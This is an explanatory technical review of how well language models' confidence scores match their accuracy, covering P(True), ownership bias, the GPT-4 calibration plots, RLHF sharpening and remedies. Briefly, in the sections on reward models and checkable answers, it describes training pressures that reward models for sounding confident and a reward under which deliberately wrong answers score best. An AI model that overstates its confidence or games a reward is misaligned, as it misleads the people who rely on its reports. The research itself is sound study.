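With the standard form, ECE ranges from 0.020 to 0.634, and much of that range reflects differences in the models' error rates. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's ECE on GSM8K equals its error rate, and DeepSeek-R1-8B's ECEs are all within 0.05 of its error rates. For these two models, P(True) is therefore nearly as saturated as the answer-token probabilities.

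P(True) was more informative for Llama-3.2-3B. The ECEs imply that this model's average P(True) was at least 0.72 on GSM8K and at most 0.51 on GSMHard. Unlike the model's length-normalized probability, P(True) fell on the harder problems, though by less than accuracy did.

The Platt scaling parameters also indicate how informative P(True) is. On GSM8K, when Llama-3.1-8B's raw P(True) rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the recalibrated probability rises from 0.62 to 0.95. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, the same increase raises it only from 0.61 to 0.67, so the fitted function gives similar probabilities to almost all of that model's answers. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE of P(True) to between 0.007 and 0.091 across the fifteen combinations.

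Staying in the same context cut the number of extra tokens by 88% on average, because the program can reuse its computations for the question and the response. Ma and colleagues describe the calibration of the two forms as comparable. The same-context form was equal or better in ten of the fifteen cases, and its average ECE was 0.198, compared with 0.185 for the new prompt. But the differences were large for the Llama models. On GSMHard, Llama-3.2-3B's ECE was 0.481 in the same context and 0.251 with a new prompt. The same-context form therefore needs testing on the model in question before anyone relies on it.

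### Confidence in the model's own answers

Kadavath and colleagues point out that the input to the base models of 2022 did not explicitly mark which text the model had written. Chat models use a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared P(True) for the same answer presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Across six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, P(True) on MMLU was 0.158 higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, with increases from 0.070 for Qwen3-30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B. The average increase was 0.195 on GSM8K, 0.094 on TruthfulQA and 0.075 on MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the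 study, had an increase of 0.076 on MMLU.

This is the reverse of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it ownership bias and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. In the main MMLU test, however, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, so the effect comes from the attribution and appears even for answers the model would not have given. The preference that Kim and Kang found is different, because their prompts didn't attribute the answers to anyone. A model judging its own answer may be subject to both.

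Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE of P(True) from 0.288 to 0.190. The base versions of the same models averaged 0.096. Lower P(True) scores were bound to help in this test, because three of every four answers were wrong. Scoring every option 0.25 would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.188. Even with the answer in the user's message, only Llama 3.1 70B (0.116) and Qwen3-30B (0.150) had better Brier scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC, so it's unclear whether the change also helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

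Ownership bias may explain part of the difference between the two forms of P(True) that Ma and colleagues compared. Their standard form puts the response in the user's message, while the same-context form leaves it in the model's own turn, where the bias should raise confidence. The two Llama models were more overconfident on GSMHard in the same-context form, as the bias would predict, but DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Thinking had lower ECEs in that form on all three datasets, which doesn't fit this explanation. The forms also differ in other ways. For example, the same-context form keeps the original instructions and the worked example in the prompt.

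### Label words and option order

P(True) also depends on how the prompt presents the two options. A model may favor the first option, the letter A or the word "True", whatever the proposed answer is. In the standard prompt, the first option is "(A) True", so any of these preferences raises P(True). *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a design that separates these effects by varying order, letters and answer words independently. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier research in which the letter mattered more than the position.

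Several experiments on related questions indicate how large the effects can be:

- In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters answered 32 yes-or-no questions by letter. When the options changed places, it contradicted itself on 18 to 28 of them, depending on the condition.
- *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects in larger models, but one of 23 percentage points for GPT-5 mini on yes-or-no questions, in favor of the option listed last.
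- *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that weak models checking answers about videos drifted toward earlier options. More capable models didn't, though they still chose the last option too rarely.

None of these experiments measured P(True) itself. The direction of the bias evidently varies between models, so one can't correct for it without testing the specific model.

A simple test for a preference for one letter or position is to ask the question twice, with the options reversed the second time. For example, P(True) might be 0.80 when "True" is option A and 0.55 when it is option B. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.20, and their average is 0.79, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69. If the preference raises the log-odds by a constant in one order and lowers them by the same constant in the other, here 0.59, averaging cancels it. A preference for the word "True" would remain, because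 the word appears in both versions.

A constant shift of this kind does not change AUROC, and Platt scaling would correct for it through the intercept. But the shift may vary between questions. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that a fixed option order changed the overall rate at which a model declined to answer by only 0.21 percentage points, although 7.8% of questions switched between an answer and a refusal when the option order changed.

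The wording of the question also affects the score. Meyer and colleagues had models state the probability that an answer was correct as a number, then asked about the same answers again, either rewording the question or asking for the probability of an error. Scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. A threshold chosen with one prompt may therefore not suit another, even if the model and the answers stay the same.

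## The GPT-4 calibration plots before and after post-training

The best-known evidence on how post-training affects token probabilities is a pair of calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The plots compare the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the same multiple-choice questions. Researchers still cite them, although newer models have surpassed GPT-4.

### What the plots show

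The questions are a subset of MMLU, each with four options labelled A to D. OpenAI took the model's log-probability for each letter, so every question contributes four data points rather than one for the chosen answer. The horizontal axis groups the letters into bins by probability, and the vertical axis shows the share of letters in each bin that were the right answer.

The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, and the ECE printed in its plot is 0.007. The post-trained model's printed ECE is 0.074, about ten times as high. Its points are furthest from the diagonal in the bins between roughly 0.6 and 0.9, where the letters were right much less often than their probabilities imply, and closer to it in the bins between 0.1 and 0.4. According to the caption, "The post-training hurts calibration significantly."

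An ECE of 0.074 may look small for such a visible change, given that some post-trained models have ECEs above 0.6 on hard arithmetic. One reason it is small is that the plots count all four answer letters. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes classwise ECE, which covers every option, from confidence ECE, which covers only the option with the highest probability. The GPT-4 figures are close to classwise ECE, assuming that OpenAI computed ECE from the same bins as the plots. Most of the letters they cover are wrong options with probabilities near zero, which leaves little room for error.

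One can roughly convert the average gap per letter into the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen answer and its accuracy. If the four probabilities add up to 1 and exactly one letter is right, total overconfidence across the bins must equal total underconfidence. An average gap of 0.074 per letter is 0.296 per question, and half of that, 0.148, is overconfidence. If this overconfidence falls mainly on the top choice, the post-trained model's confidence in its answers was about 15 percentage points higher than its accuracy. The same calculation gives 1.4 points for the base model.

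The post-trained model's ECE of 0.074 is also about what a completely saturated model, one that always gives its chosen letter a probability of 1, would produce. GPT-4's base model answered 86.4% of the full MMLU correctly. A completely saturated model with that accuracy would be overconfident by 0.136 per question on average, and its ECE, counted over all four letters, would be 0.068. The post-trained GPT-4 wasn't completely saturated, since some letters fell in the middle bins, though possibly only a few. Later OpenAI models do show strong saturation. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions for GPT-4o and 45.7% for GPT-4o mini.

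### Why a base model should be calibrated on these questions

A base model learns by minimizing log loss, also called cross-entropy. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

Suppose a model gives its top letter a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions where that letter is right only 60% of the time. If the other three letters count as one outcome, the expected loss is −0.6 · log 0.7 − 0.4 · log 0.3, or 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. Optimizing for accuracy would not favor this change, because the model chooses the same letter either way.

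Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into an argument about training. Let A be the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Multiply all of those probabilities by a factor s, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. If p̂(A) is the probability the model gives to the set and p(A) is the share of real text that falls in it, the loss is, apart from a constant,

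L(s) = −p(A) · log s + log(s · p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this function is p̂(A) − p(A). Kalai and colleagues call the size of the slope δ and use it as a measure of miscalibration. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so training hasn't reached a minimum. In the example, the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the loss is lowest at s = 0.64, which reduces the probability from 0.7 to 0.6.

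John Schulman, a core contributor to GPT-4's reinforcement learning, gave the same explanation in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said a pre-trained model ends up "very calibrated" because it has to put a probability on everything and training maximizes the log-probability.

The argument has several limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues state. It assumes that the network can approximate the rescaling by changing its weights, and that training gets close to a local minimum. It also covers only one threshold, set at one divided by the number of wrong responses, which would be one third for a question with four options and one right answer. A small δ then means only that the letters with probabilities above a third are right about as often as their combined probability implies. Errors at different levels above a third can cancel out, so this is a weaker condition than a low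 ECE. A model that had learned nothing and gave every possible response the same probability would also have a δ of zero.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to every level of confidence. They prove that a model is calibrated if and only if no adjustment from a certain family can reduce its loss. A typical adjustment lowers the probability of the most likely answer wherever that probability is 70%. They assume that base models reach this state, and argue that pre-training should not leave easy improvements unused. They also note that this assumption has to hold for the particular questions in a test, not just on average over the training text.

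Multiple-choice questions answered with a letter are especially favorable for calibration because the whole answer is one token. The model can correct its confidence in the answer by changing a single next-token distribution. With a longer answer, it would have to adjust the probabilities of its first words according to the likely meaning of the finished answer. It can do that only if it can estimate which answer it will give before it starts writing.

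Log loss rewards a model for being calibrated to its training text, whether or not that text is true. This is nearly the same as being calibrated to the truth on exam questions, because most printed answer keys are correct, but it can differ on common misconceptions. The base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and OpenAI reports large improvements after RLHF. Post-training therefore made the model more accurate on one factual benchmark while harming its calibration on another. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme example, a system that looks answers up in a database and otherwise writes "I don't know". It would make no errors, but its δ would be large because its output would be very different from the training text.

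### Why training on a reward sharpens the probabilities

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training method, so the calculation below shows one way such plots could arise, which may not be what happened to GPT-4.

RLHF replaces log loss with a reward, usually combined with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the standard objective. For a question with a few possible answers k, reference probabilities p_k, new probabilities π_k and rewards r_k, training maximizes

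Σ_k π_k · r_k − β · Σ_k π_k · log(π_k / p_k)

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, and β sets how much it counts. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so r_k − β · log(π_k / p_k) has to be the same for every answer. Solving for π_k gives

π_k = p_k · exp(r_k / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

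Take a calibrated base model that gives four letters probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03, and let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On any single question, only one letter earns the reward. But the model can't distinguish this question from others on which it has the same probabilities, and across all of them the first letter is right 60% of the time. The expected reward for each letter therefore equals its base probability. With β = 0.1:

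| Letter | Base probability = expected reward | exp(r / β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 403.4 | 242.1 | 0.975 |
| Second | 0.30 | 20.1 | 6.03 | 0.024 |
| Third | 0.07 | 2.01 | 0.141 | 0.0006 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 1.35 | 0.040 | 0.0002 |

The model now gives the first letter a probability of 97.5%, although that letter is still right only 60% of the time.

Expected reward is a weighted average, so it doesn't favor spreading probability over several answers. Drawing letters from the base probabilities earns 0.456 per question, while always choosing the first letter earns 0.60. Only the penalty keeps the model from always choosing the first letter, whose probability would be 0.68 at β = 1, 0.89 at β = 0.2 and 0.999 at β = 0.05.

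This behavior makes sense for a model meant to answer questions, because someone who asks once wants the most likely answer, not a random sample that gives the second-best answer 30% of the time. After such training, an answer's probability still describes how often the model will give it, but no longer estimates how often it is right. The model may still have usable information about its uncertainty elsewhere, for instance in the percentage it would state if asked. The plots can't show whether it does, because they include only the probabilities of the answer letters.

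RLHF usually learns its reward from comparisons between answers, which can sharpen the probabilities even more. In the Bradley–Terry model, the one that *Direct Preference Optimization* uses, a rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability σ(r_i − r_j). Suppose raters choose between two letters in proportion to the letters' chances of being right, so that they prefer the first letter in the table to the second two times out of three. The reward is then log p_k plus a constant, and the new probabilities are proportional to

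p_k^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 11. If raters favored the first letter by two to one, the trained model's odds for it are 2,048 to one, a probability of 0.9995.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for this kind of exaggeration, in which the trained model favors the preferred response more strongly than the raters did. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model comes to favor one letter strongly whether or not it is correct. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, tends to add to the exaggeration. Its loss for a single comparison keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so when only one rater has judged a pair, nothing in the loss stops training from pushing the probabilities further apart.

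The type of reward also determines whether a single temperature can reverse the sharpening. Raising probabilities to the power 11 is the same as dividing their logarithms by a temperature of 1/11, so a temperature of 11 would restore the base probabilities exactly. No single temperature would exactly reverse the effect of the table's reward for right answers, because restoring the original odds between the first and second letters would take a temperature of 5.3, while restoring those between the first and fourth would take 2.9. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, an RLHF model looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted its temperature, which suggests that its sharpening was fairly uniform.

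### What the plots leave open

The plots show GPT-4 only before and after post-training, so one can't tell from them how much each training step contributed to the change. The second plot labels the model "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, but other training may have contributed too. OpenAI also mentions extra supervised examples and rule-based reward models, which are GPT-4 classifiers that score responses against a written rubric, for example to reward refusals of harmful requests. The reference model in RLHF is itself usually a product of supervised fine-tuning, so the calculation above covers only the last part of post-training. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that supervised fine-tuning favors calibration because, like pre-training, it maximizes likelihood, while proximal policy optimization and direct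 preference optimization degrade it. The GPT-4 plots are compatible with that view but can't confirm it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the GPT-4 report for the claim that both instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration, even when accuracy improves. They attribute part of the problem to the conversational format and the ownership bias that comes with it. The caption of the GPT-4 plots doesn't give the prompts, so a difference in format between the two versions could also have contributed to the difference in calibration. OpenAI found that the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of its exams. Pure sharpening would produce this result, because it leaves the top choice on each question unchanged.

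The plots also don't show whether the post-trained model became worse at ranking its answers. OpenAI didn't report AUROC, and ECE can rise whether or not the ranking gets worse. Like temperature scaling, the reward for right answers never changes the order of the letters within a question but can change the order of questions by confidence. Suppose a calibrated base model gives the letters 0.50, 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02 on one question, and 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 on another. With β = 0.1, the top probability rises only to 0.65 on the first question, because another letter is nearly as probable, but to 0.83 on the second. The model is then more confident in the answer that is less likely to be right.

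Rounding can further damage the ranking. On MMLU, the interface returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 for more than a fifth of GPT-4o's answers. Those answers are tied, and no recalibration of that number can separate them. Even so, GPT-4o's ECE after recalibration never exceeded 0.048 in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*.

Calibration on one-letter answers is weak evidence of calibration on free-text answers, whose probabilities also depend on wording and length. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled several free-text answers to each question and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models weren't reliably calibrated in any of the three formats.

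## Which training stage harms calibration, and what repairs it

The GPT-4 plots show a model only before and after all of its post-training. Researchers who tested models one stage at a time appear to disagree about which stage harms calibration. Some blame instruction tuning, while others blame RLHF and DPO. Differences in the supervised stage's data and the number of training passes over it explain much of this disagreement.

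### One temperature for an RLHF model

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues plotted calibration curves for models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Calibration looked very poor, but a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired it on all three evaluations. On a question with two plausible options, this temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.90 to 0.71.

The paper describes this as a quick experiment and reports no ECE. It also warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. The experiment tested only finished RLHF models, so it doesn't show which part of the training harmed calibration.

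### Instruction tuning, then RLHF

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated the stages in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* by instruction-tuning the base model LLaMA-7B and then training it further with proximal policy optimization (PPO). They instruction-tuned on either Alpaca (52,000 instructions with responses from a GPT model) or 11,000 conversations that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project. They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia, and MMLU.

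Instruction tuning generally raised expected calibration error (ECE). Training on the Alpaca data harmed calibration the most, and nearly every further pass through the data made it worse. Three passes of PPO on the Alpaca model then caused no significant increase in ECE.

The setup of the PPO experiment weakens this evidence in favor of RLHF. Zhu and colleagues ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their instruction-tuning runs, LoRA caused much less harm than training all the weights, with ECE often rising by only about 0.001 as training went on. PPO may therefore have looked harmless partly because they used LoRA. It also started from a model that instruction tuning had already damaged.

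A pair of models with 33 billion parameters gives clearer evidence against instruction tuning. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, compared Llama-1 with Vicuna, a version of it that learned from conversations users had shared. These are the results on MMLU with five solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference in points |
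|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 33B | 57.8% | 58.0% | 0.2 |
| Vicuna 33B | 58.6% | 76.3% | 17.7 |

Vicuna's developers used no preference fine-tuning, yet its overconfidence is slightly larger than the roughly 15 points implied by the GPT-4 plot. RLHF may still have influenced Vicuna indirectly, because it learned from shared conversations to imitate the answers of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

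The same pattern held for Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over seven tasks, every post-trained model had a higher ECE than its base model. Solved examples in the prompt greatly improved the calibration of the large base models but made little difference to the post-trained ones.

He and colleagues trace part of this to format. They define confidence as the probability of the top letter among all tokens in the vocabulary, so a base model that tends to begin its answer with other words looks underconfident. They split the probability into two factors:

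P(letter) = P(letter | the answer starts with a letter) · P(the answer starts with a letter)

Suppose a base model starts its answer with a letter only 40% of the time, and that letter is A 70% of the time. Its confidence in A is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If five solved examples in the prompt make it start with a letter 98% of the time, its confidence in A rises to 0.69, even though its preference among the four answers hasn't changed.

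Ideally, post-training would change only the second factor. To see whether this is possible, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 13B to judge whether two questions are duplicates, then tested it on MMLU. When the loss covered only the opening bracket before the answer letter, the model learned the answer format, and its accuracy, confidence and ECE without examples in the prompt were close to those of the base model with five examples. When the loss covered the letter, with or without the bracket, the model became overconfident.

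Supervised fine-tuning and PPO each increased confidence on MMLU in two 7-billion-parameter models followed through common training pipelines, whether or not accuracy improved. This disagrees with the finding that PPO adds little calibration error, though higher confidence does not necessarily mean higher ECE.

### Why supervised training gives opposite results

He et al. attribute the harm from supervised fine-tuning to its data, in which each instruction comes with only one response, which the loss treats as certain. That can't be the whole explanation, because pre-training also supplies only one next token at each position, and log loss still rewards calibrated probabilities there. For this reason, Nakkiran et al. predict that models will be calibrated after pre-training or supervised fine-tuning. They see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with checkable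 answers, though their theory doesn't rule it out.

Repeated training on the same data is a more likely cause. On MMLU, the model that Zhu and colleagues tuned on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, and its calibration worsened only in later passes. In pre-training, by contrast, they found that the calibration of Pythia, a family of base models, mostly improved with more training. A model that sees a small dataset several times can memorize the answers. Probabilities near 1 then minimize the loss on those examples but are too high for new questions.

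The content of the data matters too. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did because its examples are more alike, but they call this mostly intuition. Another possible explanation is that a model learns to sound confident from a stronger model's answers without acquiring the knowledge behind them.

*Know When You're Wrong* compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning on labelled questions produced well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. However, the DPO setup was unusual. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected response in every pair was an empty string, so these pairs trained the model to prefer an answer over a blank response, rather than a correct answer over an incorrect one.

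*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast between supervised fine-tuning and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO increased accuracy more, but the model stayed overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on data unlike the training set.

| Study | Model | Training | Effect |
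|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic models | RLHF | Poor calibration, largely repaired by a temperature of 2.5 |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Three passes of instruction tuning, then PPO with LoRA | ECE rose in the first stage, with no significant change in the second |
| He and colleagues | Llama-1 33B and Vicuna | Instruction tuning on shared conversations | Confidence up 18.3 points, accuracy up 0.8 |
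| He and colleagues | Llama-1 7B | Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | Confidence rose in both stages |
| *Know When You’re Wrong* | Qwen3-4B | Supervised, reinforcement learning or DPO, same data | Good calibration only after supervised training |
| *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* | Models for decision tasks | Supervised or GRPO | Better calibration after supervised training, higher accuracy after GRPO |

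These experiments don't trace the harm to a single training stage. Imitating an assistant's answers over several passes can seriously harm calibration, but supervised training on correct labels can leave a model well calibrated. Training on a reward or on preferences increased confidence in all the tests except one, which used LoRA.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

Models can also overstate their confidence when asked for it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering, which is a different measure from the token probabilities in the experiments above. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, whereas the supervised models they were trained from used more of the scale.

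Leng and colleagues suspected that reward models, which learn to score responses as human raters would, were making language models overconfident. They took pairs of better and worse responses and added random confidence ratings. When they gave the same response a rating of 7 to 10 in one copy and 0 to 3 in another, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high rating, even if the response was the worse of its pair. Training with such a reward model therefore rewards a language model for sounding confident.

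They propose two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high ratings on better responses and low ratings on worse ones. The other changes the reward during PPO:

r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the reward for the response without its rating, r̄ is a running average of past rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. High confidence now raises the reward only if the response is better than average. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the retrained reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%. AUROC did not meaningfully improve (0.582, 0.557 and 0.584), so the remedies brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy but did not make it better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

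Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened ECE, but for Llama3-8B, ECE fell after PPO in nine of twelve combinations of dataset and prompt, while accuracy rose. On CommonsenseQA, judging from the ECEs, average stated confidence rose from about 0.93 to 0.94 while accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.76. A lower ECE after training therefore doesn't prove that a model has become more cautious.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

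Reasoning models now usually learn from verifiable rewards. A program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, with no penalty for guessing and no reward for stating doubt. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training makes models excessively confident in wrong answers.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares it with a reward that also scores the model's stated confidence. These are the results for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles:

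| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16.4% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Reward for correctness only | 61.7% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 61.3% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The correctness reward halved ECE, but again only because accuracy rose. Afterwards, ECE and the Brier score both equalled the error rate of 0.38, as they would if the model's confidence were always 100%. The combined reward barely reduced accuracy on these questions. On other datasets, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, reduced ECE from 0.48 to 0.20 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.65.

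The combined reward works as follows. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, the program sets y to 1 or 0, and the model receives

R = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² increases with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

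The first term is essential because the squared penalty alone can favor deliberately wrong answers. Under that penalty, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is −p(1 − p). An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would get −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would get 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that training on proper scoring rules alone may improve calibration but reduce accuracy, and gives conditions under which a reward encourages both.

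The scoring rule also matters. Replacing the square with log loss would bring the problem back, because the 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, less than the deliberate error. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) therefore limits the guarantee of accuracy and calibration to one class of proper scoring rules.

None of this makes the answer's own token probabilities more informative. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* examines 64 responses per question from a model before reinforcement learning. In almost all of them, the decision token had a probability extremely close to 1, whether the decision was right or wrong. Reinforcement learning can only make some of these responses more frequent, so it had almost no well-calibrated ones to reinforce. These probabilities near 1 fit the earlier finding that answer tokens mostly copy a conclusion the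 reasoning has reached.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) avoids the problem by reserving two tokens for confidence. The confidence score is the relative probability of the two tokens, similar to P(True). Training adjusts this score directly to reduce calibration error, while the correctness reward still trains the answer. Accuracy and calibration both improved in the two domains tested. Ma, Wen and colleagues derived that the training steps that raise accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, so they also separate the two goals. Their method matched GRPO's accuracy on mathematics and code and had the best calibration of the methods they compared.

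### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues propose another round of supervised training after preference fine-tuning. They attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a model learns to put nearly all its probability on one option. Their calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) trains the model for five passes on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medicine) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), computing the loss only on the letter of the correct answer. They tested it on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training.

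| Model | Test | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | Same sources | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.623 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.781 | 0.800 |
| Vicuna-7B | Same sources | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.434 | 0.448 |
| Vicuna-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.523 | 0.617 |
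| OLMo 2-7B | Same sources | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.621 | 0.661 |
| OLMo 2-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.664 | 0.709 |
| Mistral-7B | Same sources | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.633 | 0.651 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.757 | 0.786 |

Calibration improved in all eight cases, and accuracy rose at least slightly in each. In a comparison of chat quality, GPT-4 preferred responses from after CFT to those from before it 62% of the time for OLMo, but only 46% to 47% of the time for Vicuna and Mistral.

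Despite its name, this version of CFT contains no calibration term. Xiao and colleagues left it out because results were similar with and without it. The repair is ordinary log loss on labelled questions. The outcome agrees with the other experiments in which supervised training on correct labels produced good calibration. (Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but their appendix describes only fine-tuning on shared conversations, so its initial ECE of 0.142 is further evidence that imitation can do the harm.)

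Temperature scaling, which fits one number instead of requiring a training run, came close to CFT in several cases and slightly beat it on ARC-Challenge for Llama and Vicuna. On questions from the same sources, it also gave all four models a lower classwise ECE, which covers all four letters (for example, 0.036 against 0.080 for OLMo). This may be partly because CFT left different biases on different letters, which cancel out when the letters are pooled.

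A second version of CFT does have a drawback. It also applies the loss to the question text and adds a term that pulls confidence toward the measured accuracy of answers with similar confidence. Llama's accuracy on the same sources rose to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. On ARC-Challenge, this version was no more accurate than plain CFT, so the extra accuracy seems specific to the sources the model trained on.

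The calibration term itself did little for three of the four models. Without it, Llama had an ECE of 0.088 and an accuracy of 89.6%, so adding the term lowered its accuracy by six points without improving its calibration. Only Vicuna's ECE improved substantially, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 60.2%. A heavier weight on the term reduced Llama's ECE to 0.018 and its accuracy to 43.7%.

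Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of exactly zero. A model can become calibrated without losing accuracy if its accuracy is below this threshold, but not if it is above. The limit applies to the probabilities the network itself produces, so someone with labelled answers can still recalibrate the top probability afterwards without changing which letter the model chooses.

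### When a temperature is enough

He and colleagues tested Kadavath's temperature of 2.5 on Llama-2-Chat 70B, separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They compared it with a temperature fitted to five labelled questions per subject, and with one chosen to bring the model's probabilities on those five questions as close as possible to those of its base model. These are the ECEs for some of the subjects:

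| Subject | Raw | Temperature 2.5 | Fitted to five labels | Fitted to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 0.313 | 0.077 | 0.266 | 0.048 |
| High school mathematics | 0.202 | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| High school government and politics | 0.051 | 0.146 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Jurisprudence | 0.072 | 0.235 | 0.257 | 0.150 |
| Average of all 57 subjects | 0.174 | 0.112 | 0.150 | 0.096 |

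The fixed temperature improved 42 subjects and made 15 worse, mostly ones where the model was already well calibrated. One number lowers confidence in every subject, including those where high confidence was justified. Five labels are too few to choose a separate temperature for each subject, because accuracy on five questions says little about accuracy on the rest. The base model supplies more information per question, namely a full set of probabilities, and needs no labels. But the method requires access to the base model and only works if that model is well calibrated. (Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, so sampling noise accounts for part of every ECE in the table.)

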